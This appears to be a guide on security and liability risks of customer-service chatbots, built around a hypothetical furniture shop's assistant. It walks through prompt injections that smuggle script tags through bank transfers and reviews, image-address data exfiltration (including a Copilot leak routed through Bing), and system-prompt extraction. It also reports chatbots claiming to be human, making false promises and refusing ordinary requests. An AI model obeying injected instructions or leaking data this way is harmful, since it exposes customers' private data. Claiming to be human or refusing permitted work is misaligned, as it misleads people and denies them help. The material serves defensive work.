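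The testers also delivered the code through the reference text on two one-cent transfers. Bank references cannot contain angle brackets, so the testers wrote "(lt)" and "(gt)" instead and asked the model to decode them, which turned harmless text into a working tag. In the recorded demonstration, the testers repeated some of the instructions in the chat, partly to avoid sending too many hostile transfers through a live bank, so they did not fully show that a transfer alone would work. The bank fixed the flaw on 15 July 2026, about two and a half hours after acknowledging the report.

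### How an image carries data out

Private data can leave the page without any script. Many chat windows accept Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and convert Markdown images to HTML. The browser fetches these images automatically, and the address it requests can contain private data.

In Version B, a leak could run like this:

1. A customer asks about a delivery, and the server adds the order record to the prompt.
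2. The customer asks whether the sofa is comfortable, and the server adds some reviews, one of which contains a hostile instruction.
3. The model follows the instruction and ends its answer with an image. The image's address is on the attacker's server and includes the customer's name and postcode.
4. The customer's browser requests the image.
5. The attacker reads the name and postcode in the server's log.

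The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the customer may notice nothing. A link can carry the same data, but the customer has to click on it. Either way, the attacker gets only what the model could put in the address, which is another reason not to put order records and strangers' reviews in the same prompt.

Roman Samoilenko demonstrated the technique against ChatGPT in April 2023, according to Willison. That December, OpenAI began checking whether each image was safe before displaying it, though not yet in its iPhone app. Willison thought this solution was half-baked because an attacker might still hide data in a file name or in the first part of an address.

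A more recent case affected Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains how the security firm Varonis combined three weaknesses. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Text at the end of that address went straight to Copilot as a prompt telling it to find an email and put its title into an image address.

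Microsoft had a defence against HTML in Copilot's answers, but applied it only once an answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as the model writes them, so the browser requested the image before the defence took effect. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but these included Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's image search fetches the image at any address it receives, so it passed the request, with the email's title in it, to the attacker's server.

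An email's subject line is sometimes enough to take over an account, because many services put security codes there. Taler adds that Copilot could reach anything the victim could, including meeting notes and salary files. Microsoft's notice on the flaw (CVE-2026-42824), *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is dated 4 June 2026. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale. It had already fixed the problem and had no record of anyone exploiting it.

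Tools that fetch web pages can leak data in a similar way without involving the browser. Willison reports that in May 2023 Johann Rehberger used a hostile web page to make ChatGPT read the user's latest email through one plugin and send out a summary through another. The second plugin sent the summary by requesting a web address with the summary attached. Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent such leaks, but Willison also reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in that design in 2026.

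### Displaying output safely

Encoding is the most reliable way to stop scripts. Before inserting the answer, the page replaces each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code that makes the browser display it as text. For example, an opening angle bracket becomes `&lt;`, and the test tag appears on the screen as harmless text. As with a parameterised query, the developer doesn't need to know which attacks to expect. The bank used this kind of fix.

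The right encoding depends on where the text goes. HTML encoding suits the body of a page, but text inside a script or a link's address needs different treatment. A link can contain code instead of an address, so the page should also check that each link begins with http:// or https://. The shop has to encode the answer everywhere it appears, including the support agent's screen, because code that is harmless in the chat window may run in the staff's log viewer. OWASP extends the principle to database queries and email templates that include model output.

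Encoding everything also removes the formatting, so shops that want bold type and lists can use a sanitiser, a program that removes anything dangerous from HTML. A good one removes every tag that isn't on a short list of permitted tags. Lists of forbidden items are much weaker. For example, the bank's filter blocked the well-known `onerror` but missed an obscure alternative that Positive Security found on a public list. A sanitiser also has to process each piece of the answer before the browser renders it, which Microsoft's defence did not do.

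Cybernews also recommends strict limits on the characters that visitors may type. Such limits help, but they cannot replace checks on the output, because in the case of the one-cent transfers the model's output contained angle brackets even though its input had none.

A content security policy (CSP), which the server sends with the page, adds a second layer of protection by telling the browser where it may load scripts, images and other material from. A strict policy also blocks code written inside tags, so it can stop a script that the sanitiser missed. The bank had no such policy. A CSP normally does not restrict links, because visitors are free to leave the site.

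An approved domain can still leak data if it forwards the requests it receives or lets a stranger see them. In two of the cases below, both described by Willison, the attacker used a service that anyone can sign up for.

| Product | What the policy allowed | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Writer.com, 2023 | CloudFront, a hosting service | The attacker hosted the image there |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Google's own domains | The attacker ran a small program on Google's Apps Script service |
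| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Bing | Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address |

Writer.com, like the bank, at first misjudged the report, replying that it did not consider the leak a security issue. The route for the leak appeared to be closed about two weeks later.

A help page can avoid most of this by never loading an image from an address the model wrote. If the furniture shop wants to show product photos, the model can output a product number and the server can look up the picture. The page can allow only links to the shop's own site, or show the full destination and ask the visitor to confirm. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP's 2026 entry on output handling fell to tenth place but now covers displays that fetch outside material automatically.

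### Why hidden instructions will be read

The model often leaks data by writing it in its answer rather than in an image address. The system prompt is the usual target because every conversation contains it.

In May 2023, Marvin von Hagen got GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, to reveal its instructions by posing as a developer at OpenAI. The instructions included a rule against revealing them. Willison advised against bothering with such rules, because they only make the eventual leak more embarrassing.

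That advice still makes sense. A rule against revealing the prompt is itself just another instruction in the prompt, and a visitor can try to get round it as many times as the page allows. A filter that blocks the exact wording may miss a translation or a paraphrase. Visitors can also work out many of the rules from which questions the assistant refuses. An attacker has to succeed only once, because a prompt posted online stays available to everybody.

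OWASP's 2026 list therefore advises developers to assume that people can discover anything hidden in the prompt, and renames the risk "hidden context exposure". SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* explains that hidden context includes retrieved documents and tool descriptions as well as the system prompt.

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the operator put in it. If the furniture shop's prompt tells the model to be polite and discuss only furniture, a leak does the shop almost no harm. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps. If the prompt tells the assistant to approve any refund under £50 without asking for a photo, visitors learn what to claim. A leaked password or access key is worse, because an attacker can use it directly on another system. Tool descriptions fall in between. They contain no secrets themselves, but an attacker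 who knows the refund tool's name and the details it requires can write a better injection.

Keys belong in the server's code, where the model never sees them. The refund limit belongs there too, because a limit in the prompt is weak even if it stays secret.

### Other people's data

A help page that searches a store of documents can reveal anything in the store. If someone has copied the whole company drive into it, a question about sofa prices might retrieve next month's unannounced discounts or a letter about a customer's complaint. Even a visitor with no hostile intent can cause such a leak, because the search picks passages by their similarity to the question, regardless of who is asking.

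Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* recommends labelling each document with who may read it and applying that restriction before the search. An instruction to keep certain passages confidential comes too late, since the model has already received them. PortSwigger suggests a simpler rule of giving the model only data that the least privileged user may see. For a public page like Version A, this means documents that the shop would be happy to publish.

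Version B has to retrieve private records to be useful, so the server must decide whose records to fetch. It should take the customer's identity from the login, never from the conversation. Suppose a visitor who placed order 4417 asks about order 4418. If the lookup tool accepts any order number, the assistant may reveal a stranger's address. This requires no prompt injection, so making the model resistant to attacks would not prevent it.

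A cache can also leak one customer's data to another without any attack. To save money, an operator may store answers and reuse them when a similar question arrives. This works well for "Can I return a sofa after 30 days?", which has the same answer for everyone, but the second customer to ask "Where is my order?" could receive the first one's delivery details. To prevent this, the operator can store answers separately for each customer, or reuse only those that the model based entirely on public documents.

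Training a model on old support conversations can also expose customers' data later. PortSwigger warns that customers inevitably type sensitive details into such systems, and that a visitor may recover some of them by asking the model to complete a phrase. Access rules cannot prevent this, because the details are in the model's weights and the model cannot reliably restrict them to their owner.

Saved conversations also need protection. The server usually gives each one an identifier so that the visitor can return to it. If the server shows a conversation to anyone who supplies its identifier, a stranger who guesses or obtains the identifier can read what the visitor typed. Poorly checked identifiers were among the four weaknesses in Eurostar's chatbot, although Pen Test Partners did not show that they exposed anyone's conversation. As with any private web page, the server should check that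 the conversation belongs to the person requesting it and use identifiers too long and random to guess.

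## Reputational and legal harm from what the model says

Some answers do harm just by being read, even if no script runs and no private record leaks. For example, the furniture shop's assistant might insult a customer, get the returns period wrong or promise a discount that doesn't exist.

Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, sorted such failures into ten types for the US research organisation MITRE. They searched a public database of news reports and kept 52 incidents in which a chatbot or similar system had produced text that caused harm or plausibly could. Seven of the types concern the content of the text:

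- false information
- "performative utterances", words that amount to an act, such as accepting an offer
- information that helps someone do something dangerous or illegal
- bad advice, or no useful answer at all
- leaked personal or company data
- toxic or disrespectful content
- biased statements and recommendations

The other three arise when a chatbot seems like a person. It may take on a role that doesn't suit it, users may become attached to it, or it may join in their violent or abusive fantasies. Attachment and fantasy are mostly problems for companion apps.

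On a help page, most of this harm comes from offensive answers, false answers and answers that commit the operator to something. A visitor may get any of these deliberately or by asking an honest question. The table gives an example of each, two of them invented.

| Answer | The visitor was trying to get it | The visitor asked in good faith |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | DPD's chatbot swears for a customer who asked it to (2024) | Virgin Money's chatbot objects to the word "virgin" (2025) |
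| False | Invented: a visitor argues with the assistant until it agrees that the shop's sofas are unsafe | Air Canada's chatbot misstates the rules on bereavement fares (2022) |
| Commitment | A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agrees to sell a car for one dollar (2023) | Invented: the assistant offers a late customer a refund that the shop does not give |

### Offensive answers

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp could not get parcel firm DPD's chatbot to transfer him to a human. According to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), he instead asked it to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was, and it did both. DPD blamed a faulty system update.

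A company can face this harm even if it buys its chatbot software from a specialist. The news site The Information reported that Sierra, a start-up valued at $10 billion, apologised to the clothing company Gap in 2025 after a "bad actor" got Gap's chatbot, which ran on Sierra's software, to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The reporter then tried two other companies' chatbots. Without any tricks, the reporter got one to recommend an amount of vodka for a holiday party and the other to give advice on a first dose of magic mushrooms.

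Some provoked answers could cause harm as well as embarrassment. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes a test in which Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, refused to help researchers find a basic item of clothing but gave them a detailed list of places to get dangerous chemicals.

Virgin Money's chatbot gave offence without provocation by treating the word "virgin", part of the company's own name, as unacceptable. A safeguard that checks for sexual language probably caused the embarrassment.

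### False answers

Most false answers go to users who ask in good faith. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how, in April 2025, a support chatbot told a customer of the coding tool Cursor that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. A co-founder explained on Reddit that there was no such policy, but by then the news had spread there and on another forum. Such limits are common enough in software that the answer looked plausible, and nothing in its wording would have warned the customer that it was false.

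New York City's chatbot for business owners gave worse advice, which could have led anyone who followed it to break the law. Vice's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* recounts that journalists found it advising landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. Stanley and Lettie record that the city launched the chatbot in 2023, then added a disclaimer and described the launch as a test after the errors came out. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the service in early 2026, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at about half a million dollars.

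The case closest to a shop's help page involves a German beauty clinic. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the clinic's website chatbot whether the two doctors who run it were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said they were. When asked in two other ways, it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The doctors had never completed any specialist training. All three answers praised their expertise or offered to book an appointment, and some did both.

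According to the clinic, the chatbot drew only on the clinic's own web pages and frequently asked questions, and both sides agreed that these contained no false claim about the two doctors. But the website had at some point advertised that other doctors at the clinic held such titles. The model may have applied a true statement about those doctors to the wrong people, and the leading question could have contributed to the error.

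A chatbot can also give false answers about itself. In early 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained about Olive, its phone assistant. PerishableNews' *Supermarket Giant Reins in AI Assistant Claiming to be Human* (2026) summarises reports that Olive claimed to be human and told callers about its life and family. An American Express cardholder posted a chat in which a support agent called David claimed to be human. NDTV's *AI Chatbot Pretends To Be Human* reports that the cardholder asked David for a haiku and that David refused at first, then wrote one. Such claims seldom cost customers money, but they give people a reason to doubt everything else the application tells them.

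The shop will hear about most of its assistant's offensive answers but only some of its false ones, because a false answer looks the same to a customer as a true one. A customer who misses a returns deadline because of a wrong answer may never learn of the error.

### Answers that commit the operator

In December 2023, Chris Bakke instructed the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to end each answer by calling it a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, worth at least $70,000. PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* quotes the reply, which accepted the offer in the words Bakke had supplied.

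This was a direct prompt injection, and other visitors found more. The Decoder reported that Colin Fraser posed as the dealership's manager and got $1,333 off a smaller car and a weekend at a resort. The dealership added a guardrail, but another visitor evaded it by posing as the head of OpenAI, and the dealership then switched the chat off. Bakke never got the car, because the dealership refused to honour the deal.

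Users can draw some commitments from a model with much less effort. In 2025, a Chinese user argued with a general-purpose AI app about a university campus. The app kept repeating its mistake, stated that the user would receive 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which the user did.

False statements and commitments overlap. If the shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that sofas can be returned within 60 days, the customer will read the answer as a promise. Version B can also issue the refund. The shop then has to recover money it has already paid, which is harder than refusing to pay.

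### From a chat window to a news story

In Version A, only the visitor sees the answer. This strongly protects against malicious scripts but not against reputational or legal harm, because the visitor can publish a screenshot. McCallum (2023), in *Risk Management for AI Chatbots*, noticed early on that people were posting these screenshots as trophies. Such a screenshot is easy to make, is funny without explanation and shows a well-known company's name.

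After someone posts a chatbot's answer, other people usually try the same thing, as they did with the Chevrolet dealer. Journalists then tend to report the story, and the operator takes the chatbot down. One post about DPD's chatbot had 800,000 views within 24 hours. This can happen even if nobody believed or acted on the original answer.

Losing the chatbot also costs money. If the furniture shop had to switch off its assistant for a month and staff answered a quarter of the 20,000 questions at £3 each, the shop would spend £15,000, not counting lost sales.

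Lost sales are much harder to measure. The reports on Chevrolet, DPD and Gap give at most a count of views. Stanley and Lettie cite a firmer number, an 8% fall in Google's shares in February 2023 after the company published an advertisement for its chatbot Bard without noticing a false statement in it. But this was Google's own advertisement for its main AI product, and investors may have cared more about what the mistake suggested about Google's position in AI than about the mistake itself. The fall in share price is a poor guide to what a chatbot's rude poem would cost a parcel firm, let alone a furniture shop.

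CX Foundation, a trade publication, argues that such an incident becomes a serious crisis of trust only if it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. It has no sales figures to support this, but the cases fit. The answers about bereavement fares and doctors' titles led to legal rulings, whereas the jokes about DPD resulted in a repair.

### Forged screenshots and what logs can prove

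A fake screenshot can do as much damage as a real one. In spring 2026, posts claimed that McDonald's customer-service assistant would debug computer code for free. The posts drew 1.6 million views, according to one summary. A source told Fast Company that McDonald's had investigated, found no evidence of this and believed the images were fraudulent.

A month earlier, a similar story had circulated about the restaurant chain Chipotle. The company's spokesperson said the post was "Photoshopped" and that its chatbot neither used generative AI nor could write code. CX Foundation nevertheless treated the incident as real and reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem, though if Chipotle is right, there was nothing to fix. Chipotle's denial is also stronger than one based on a search of the records because, if true, it rules out the chatbot having written any code.

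Forging a screenshot of a model's reply takes little skill, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then take a genuine screenshot of the altered page. Most operators cannot disprove a forgery by arguing that their model could not have written the text, since it could have produced almost anything. They need logs that show what it actually wrote.

If the server recorded every answer, the shop can search the log for the text in the picture. A match confirms that the answer was real, and the log also contains the messages before it. A picture of only the last line of Bakke's chat shows a dealer selling a car for a dollar and leaves out the earlier messages, in which Bakke dictated the reply.

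Finding no match in the log is weaker evidence. The shop has to know that the log covers every channel and every day, and that nobody has deleted anything. It also has to record the answers as they arrive from the provider, because a log copied from a history that the visitor's browser sends back could contain forged replies. Asking the model the same question again proves little, because answers vary.

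Outsiders still have to trust the shop, because it controls the log. The shop could store a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an independent service, so that anyone could later detect a change, but the fingerprint would not show that the original log was complete. Keeping records also puts customers' privacy at risk, since they type personal details into the chat. Deleting conversations after 90 days reduces that risk, but the shop then cannot disprove a fake screenshot of an older chat.

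In a legal dispute, a customer's copy of what the model said may be enough evidence. Moffatt supplied a screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot, and an airline employee had already admitted in an email that the chatbot's words were misleading. In a 2026 case against Google, a Munich court accepted emailed copies and a printout as sufficient evidence for an interim order. An operator that wants to dispute such a copy needs its own record of the output.

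### When the operator is liable

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but received no refund.

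The tribunal used the ordinary Canadian test for negligent misrepresentation. Under that test, the company is liable if it owes the customer a duty of care and carelessly makes an untrue or misleading statement, and the customer reasonably relies on the statement and suffers a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission". A chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for all of it. The page the chatbot linked to did not help the airline either, because customers have no reason to think that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

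Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees. The damages were the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, so the airline ended up giving the discount its chatbot had described.

The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the most cited ruling on AI chatbots may not concern a language model. This makes little difference to the reasoning, because the small-claims tribunal treated the chatbot's answer like any other text on the airline's site. The tribunal's decision does not bind any court.

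A higher court reached a similar result in the case of the German clinic. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the clinic for misleading commercial practices and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it said. The court replied that a business can act through software, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already ruled in a case about a program that assembled contracts without human involvement.

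The ruling depended on the clinic's control over the chatbot. After the complaint, the clinic switched the chatbot off and had it altered so it could no longer describe the doctors as specialists. The court took the ease of that repair as proof that the clinic decisively influenced what the chatbot told people. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that supplying the chatbot with only correct data did not protect the clinic. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal.

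It was enough that the answers could mislead consumers into a decision, so no patient had to come forward. The clinic had to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter, plus the costs of the case. The order not to repeat the claims is more serious, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. Complying is harder with a language model than with a static page, because the operator can't just delete a sentence and has to make sure that no future wording of the question brings the claim back.

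DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and German cases as early signs that judges will hold chatbots to the same standards as static web pages.

### Statements about other people

A false answer may also harm someone who never visited the page. If a visitor asks the furniture shop's assistant whether a rival's sofas are a fire hazard, a false "yes" could damage the rival.

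A regional court in Munich dealt with a claim of this kind on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had associated two publishing companies with scams and subscription traps. The court found that the system had connected the companies with unrelated businesses, although none of the pages it linked to did so. The search included the German word for "scam", but Google's own autocomplete had suggested it.

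German courts treat an ordinary search engine leniently because it only points to what others have written. But a Munich court held that an AI summary is Google's own statement, since it has its own wording, structure and, in this case, false claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal.

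The radio host Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. In 2023, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and after several failed attempts it produced a false story that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the court gave three independent reasons for its ruling, one of which was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist had seen warnings about errors, established within about an hour and a half that the story was untrue, and never published it.

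Goldman (2025) argues in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the defamation claim was so weak that the ruling offers few lessons. A case where readers believed the false story and the victim lost work would be a much better test.

### Why the promise of 100,000 yuan was not binding

The Hangzhou court dismissed the Chinese user's claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make a promise itself. The provider had not used it to communicate any intention to pay, so the promise was not the provider's either. The user also could not reasonably rely on such a statement from a system known to be unpredictable.

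The court also rejected the claim over the false information. It found that the provider was not at fault, because the provider had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's standard safeguards. The user had suffered no actual loss.

The facts of this case differ from those of *Moffatt*, which it seems to contradict, in ways that matter to a shop. The Chinese app answered questions on every subject, and the court thought it unrealistic to expect the provider to check all its answers. A furniture shop's assistant covers few subjects, and the shop already knows the correct answers. Moffatt was also asking an airline about its own fares, whereas the app's users were asking about a campus that the provider didn't run.

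The remedy sought also affects liability. The Canadian and Chinese claims were for money, and both depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care. In Munich, the publishers wanted an order to stop, which the court noted does not require fault. An operator may therefore have to prevent a repetition even if it took all reasonable care.

Mondaq's legal analysis *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* separates two questions that operators tend to confuse: whether the chatbot had the authority to change the terms of a contract, and whether the customer reasonably relied on what it told them. A company can win on authority and still lose on reliance. Bakke would have struggled with both, since he told the chatbot what to say and can hardly have believed the price. A customer who asks about late returns and gets a specific but wrong answer is in a much stronger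 position.

The same analysis describes how a chatbot can fail even when its answer is accurate. A bank customer tells the chatbot that they didn't make a payment, and it replies with general advice on account security. Under US rules, the customer's message can oblige the bank to investigate, depending on its content and the channel. If nobody at the bank sees the message, the bank may miss a deadline. The furniture shop has milder versions of this problem, such as when a customer uses the chat to cancel an order or report a collapsed bunk bed. The server should send such messages to a person.

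Insurers have begun to cover some of these losses. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London launched policies, sold through the start-up Armilla, that pay for court claims by customers or third parties harmed by a faulty AI product.

### Whether disclaimers help

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in Georgia and the provider in Hangzhou. Both companies ran general-purpose tools, and in both cases the user had seen the warnings or could hardly have missed them.

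They are likely to do less for a business that answers questions about itself. The German clinic lost despite arguing that people know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' correct profiles on its website. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links and knew that they should. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse the person who made it, that the summary itself carried no warning, and that the summaries would lose much of their value if everybody had to check every link. A shop that invites customers to ask about returns would have the same difficulty arguing that they should not have believed the reply.

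Mondaq's analysis calls a disclaimer "one fact in the reliance analysis". A general warning counts for less if the page addresses the customer by name, can access the account, answers without qualification and makes it hard to reach a human. These conditions fit Version B much better than Version A.

A warning may not protect the customer. Stanley and Lettie note that controlled studies do not support the idea that disclaimers make people use chatbots more responsibly, and suggest that hedged wording in the answer itself may work better. A customer can learn what is uncertain from an answer like "I couldn't find a rule for opened mattresses, so please check with our staff", but not from a disclaimer at the foot of the window.

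If the shop does use a warning, it should be able to prove what the warning was. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises AI providers to keep dated versions of their on-screen warnings and terms, along with logs of incidents.

### Grounding answers in approved text

Many operators reduce false answers by grounding the model, which means giving it approved text and telling it to answer only from that text. The furniture shop's server already does this when it retrieves the returns policy and adds it to the prompt.

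An answer can still go wrong in several ways. The search may miss the right passage, and the model may then make up a plausible answer. The search may find an old policy alongside the new one. Or the model may misread the right text, perhaps by applying the rule for sofas to a mattress. Stanley and Lettie point out that the search is less likely to find everything relevant in a larger store of documents, and that answers then tend to stray further from their sources.

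The quality of the documents therefore matters at least as much as the choice of model. CX Foundation mentions a bank whose contact centre had a knowledge base of 15,000 articles, which one specialist considered unusable. The bank took 50 of its best agents off their normal work for three months to rewrite the answers. A furniture shop could start by deleting expired promotions and stating the returns period on only one page.

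Grounding can also make the model refuse too often. If the shop tells the model to refuse whenever the text does not settle a question, it will turn away some customers whose question the text answers in different words. For example, a customer may ask about a "settee" when the policy mentions only sofas. The shop should test the model with questions its documents answer, counting wrong answers and needless refusals, and with questions they do not answer, where the model should say so. A single accuracy score can hide a large shift towards either wrong answers or needless refusals.

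Ordinary code can catch some of the remaining errors. If an answer contains a price, a percentage or a number of days, the server can check whether the same figure appears in the retrieved passage. This would catch a 60-day returns period when the policy allows 30, but it would miss a figure taken from the wrong rule in that passage.

Stanley and Lettie also list the option of asking several models and returning the answer most of them give. This costs more and helps only if the models make different mistakes. If they all receive the same outdated policy, they will probably agree on the wrong answer.

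### Output moderation and wrongly blocked questions

Output moderation checks the model's answers, usually with a list of forbidden words or a small classifier. It suits offensive answers, which are often recognisable from the words alone. It does little against false answers, because a sentence like "You can return it within 60 days" looks harmless even when it is wrong.

Every such filter makes two kinds of error. It lets some bad answers through, and it blocks some good ones. On a help page, the second kind can easily be more frequent, because almost all the answers are harmless. Suppose that 10 of the shop's 20,000 answers a month are offensive, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It then stops 9 offensive answers and

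19,990 × 0.01 ≈ 200 harmless ones.

About 96% of the answers the filter blocks are fine. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever offensive answers are rare. If the shop could reduce wrongful blocks to 0.1%, only about 20 honest customers a month would have an answer blocked.

Real rates depend on the filter, the setting and the kind of content. Stanley and Lettie observe that detection works better for some categories of harm than for others, so a seller's average is a poor guide to how the filter will do on a particular page. The shop should test the filter on its own past questions, including awkward ones about a missing screw or how to kill woodworm. The sample has to be fairly large. If the filter blocks none of 300 honest questions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, the rate that blocked 200 customers in the example, because a filter with that rate has about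 a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 questions (0.99^300).

Lists of forbidden words are especially crude. McCallum warns that they miss a good deal and also produce many false alarms. The German clinic, for example, told the model to answer neutrally when a question contained the word for "specialist", and added a filter that suppressed the word in the output. This stopped the false claims about the two doctors, but it would also block a true answer about any colleague who did hold a specialist title. With a court order in prospect, the clinic may have considered that acceptable.

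Like a sanitiser, the filter has to finish before the page displays the text. Otherwise a visitor can screenshot an insult before the filter removes it.

If the application blocks a message with only a refusal, the customer is stuck. Beauchamp started asking for poems because he could not reach a person. When the refusal includes a short apology and a link to a human agent, a wrongful block inconveniences the customer but doesn't lose the sale.

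### Fixed replies

For its most consequential questions, the shop can display replies that a person wrote and approved. The model, or a simpler program, only works out what the visitor is asking. Older chatbots worked entirely like this. Stanley and Lettie suggest using approved replies for high-stakes questions and generated ones for the rest.

A fixed reply about the returns period cannot contain an invented number, and the shop can show exactly what it told the customer. But the program can still pick the wrong reply. If it mistakes a question about a faulty sofa for one about an unwanted sofa, the customer gets accurate text about the wrong rule. The shop should measure how often the program picks the wrong reply, and how often it finds no match for a question that has an approved reply.

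The assistant should similarly be kept from making commitments. The shop's catalogue and checkout should set every price, and the assistant should link to those pages instead of quoting prices. Bakke's chatbot could agree to a price of one dollar because it was allowed to discuss prices.

The more replies an operator writes in advance, the less it gains from having a language model. Bret Taylor, who runs Sierra and chairs OpenAI's board, told a conference that a company using free-form answers has to accept some it disagrees with. Taylor thinks removing all that freedom removes the reason for using the technology. The furniture shop can use prewritten replies for returns, refunds, guarantees and product safety, and let the model answer freely on other questions, such as which cushions go with a green sofa.

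Human writers also make mistakes. When Woolworths' assistant, Olive, told stories about its mother, the company traced them to text that people had written to make Olive more personable, and removed that part of the script.

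## Off-topic use

A furniture shop's model that can suggest cushions for a green sofa can also write a school essay or fix a computer program, because the shop rents a general-purpose model. A use is off-topic if it falls outside the purpose for which the operator offered the model, regardless of what the visitor intended or how harmless the answer is.

The subject of a request doesn't always show whether it fits the application's purpose. A shop that sells linen sofas would probably be glad to explain how to get red wine out of linen, even though the question isn't about anything in its catalogue. A student who asks for a 2,000-word essay on the history of the sofa is using the shop's model for homework, even though the essay is about furniture. Somebody at the shop has to decide such cases and write the decisions down, because neither a model nor a filter can infer them from the word "furniture".

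News reports often mislabel off-topic use as another threat. When posts claimed that a restaurant chain's chatbot would write code, CX Foundation called it jailbreaking and Fast Company called it prompt injection. Neither label fits well. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), a study by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, separates off-topic prompts, which may be harmless, from jailbreaks. And if the system prompt doesn't limit the chatbot to certain topics, an off-topic request doesn't override any instruction.

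One off-topic question also costs almost nothing, unlike a cost exhaustion attack. Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI quoted by SoylentNews, estimates that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a simple program more than 2,000. At an invented price of £10 per million tokens, 2,000 tokens would cost the shop 2p.

Off-topic answers can also include medical and legal advice that the operator never meant to give, a risk the GovTech study mentions. The chatbot on the website of the search start-up Glean, which recommended an amount of vodka to The Information, also responded to requests for medical and legal advice about a guest injured at the party.

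### Chipotle's chatbot

In 2023, people got free Python code from a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot until the dealer limited it to questions about cars, according to The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support*. In March 2026, viral posts claimed that people were doing the same with Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot.

Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how one developer, Maksim Soltan, found a way to use Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, from outside the company's own pages and advertised "free inference via fast food". Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, built on this to make ChipotlAI Max, a version of the open-source coding assistant OpenCode that sent its requests to Pepper instead of a paid model. According to Gizmodo, Chipotle quickly changed its product to prevent this.

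The June project posed a different problem from the March posts, even if both were real. Someone typing coding questions into a chat window gets bored after a few messages, but a coding assistant can send requests all day while its owner works.

Some evidence supports Chipotle's denial that Pepper used generative AI or could write code. Pepper dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and Gizmodo reports that it runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft. TechTarget described Pepper as using natural language processing, a broad term that covers much simpler software than a language model. CX Foundation traced the Chipotle story to a LinkedIn post by the head of Docket, a company it lists among those that help test such chatbots. The poster therefore had a commercial interest in the subject, but that is not evidence that the post was forged.

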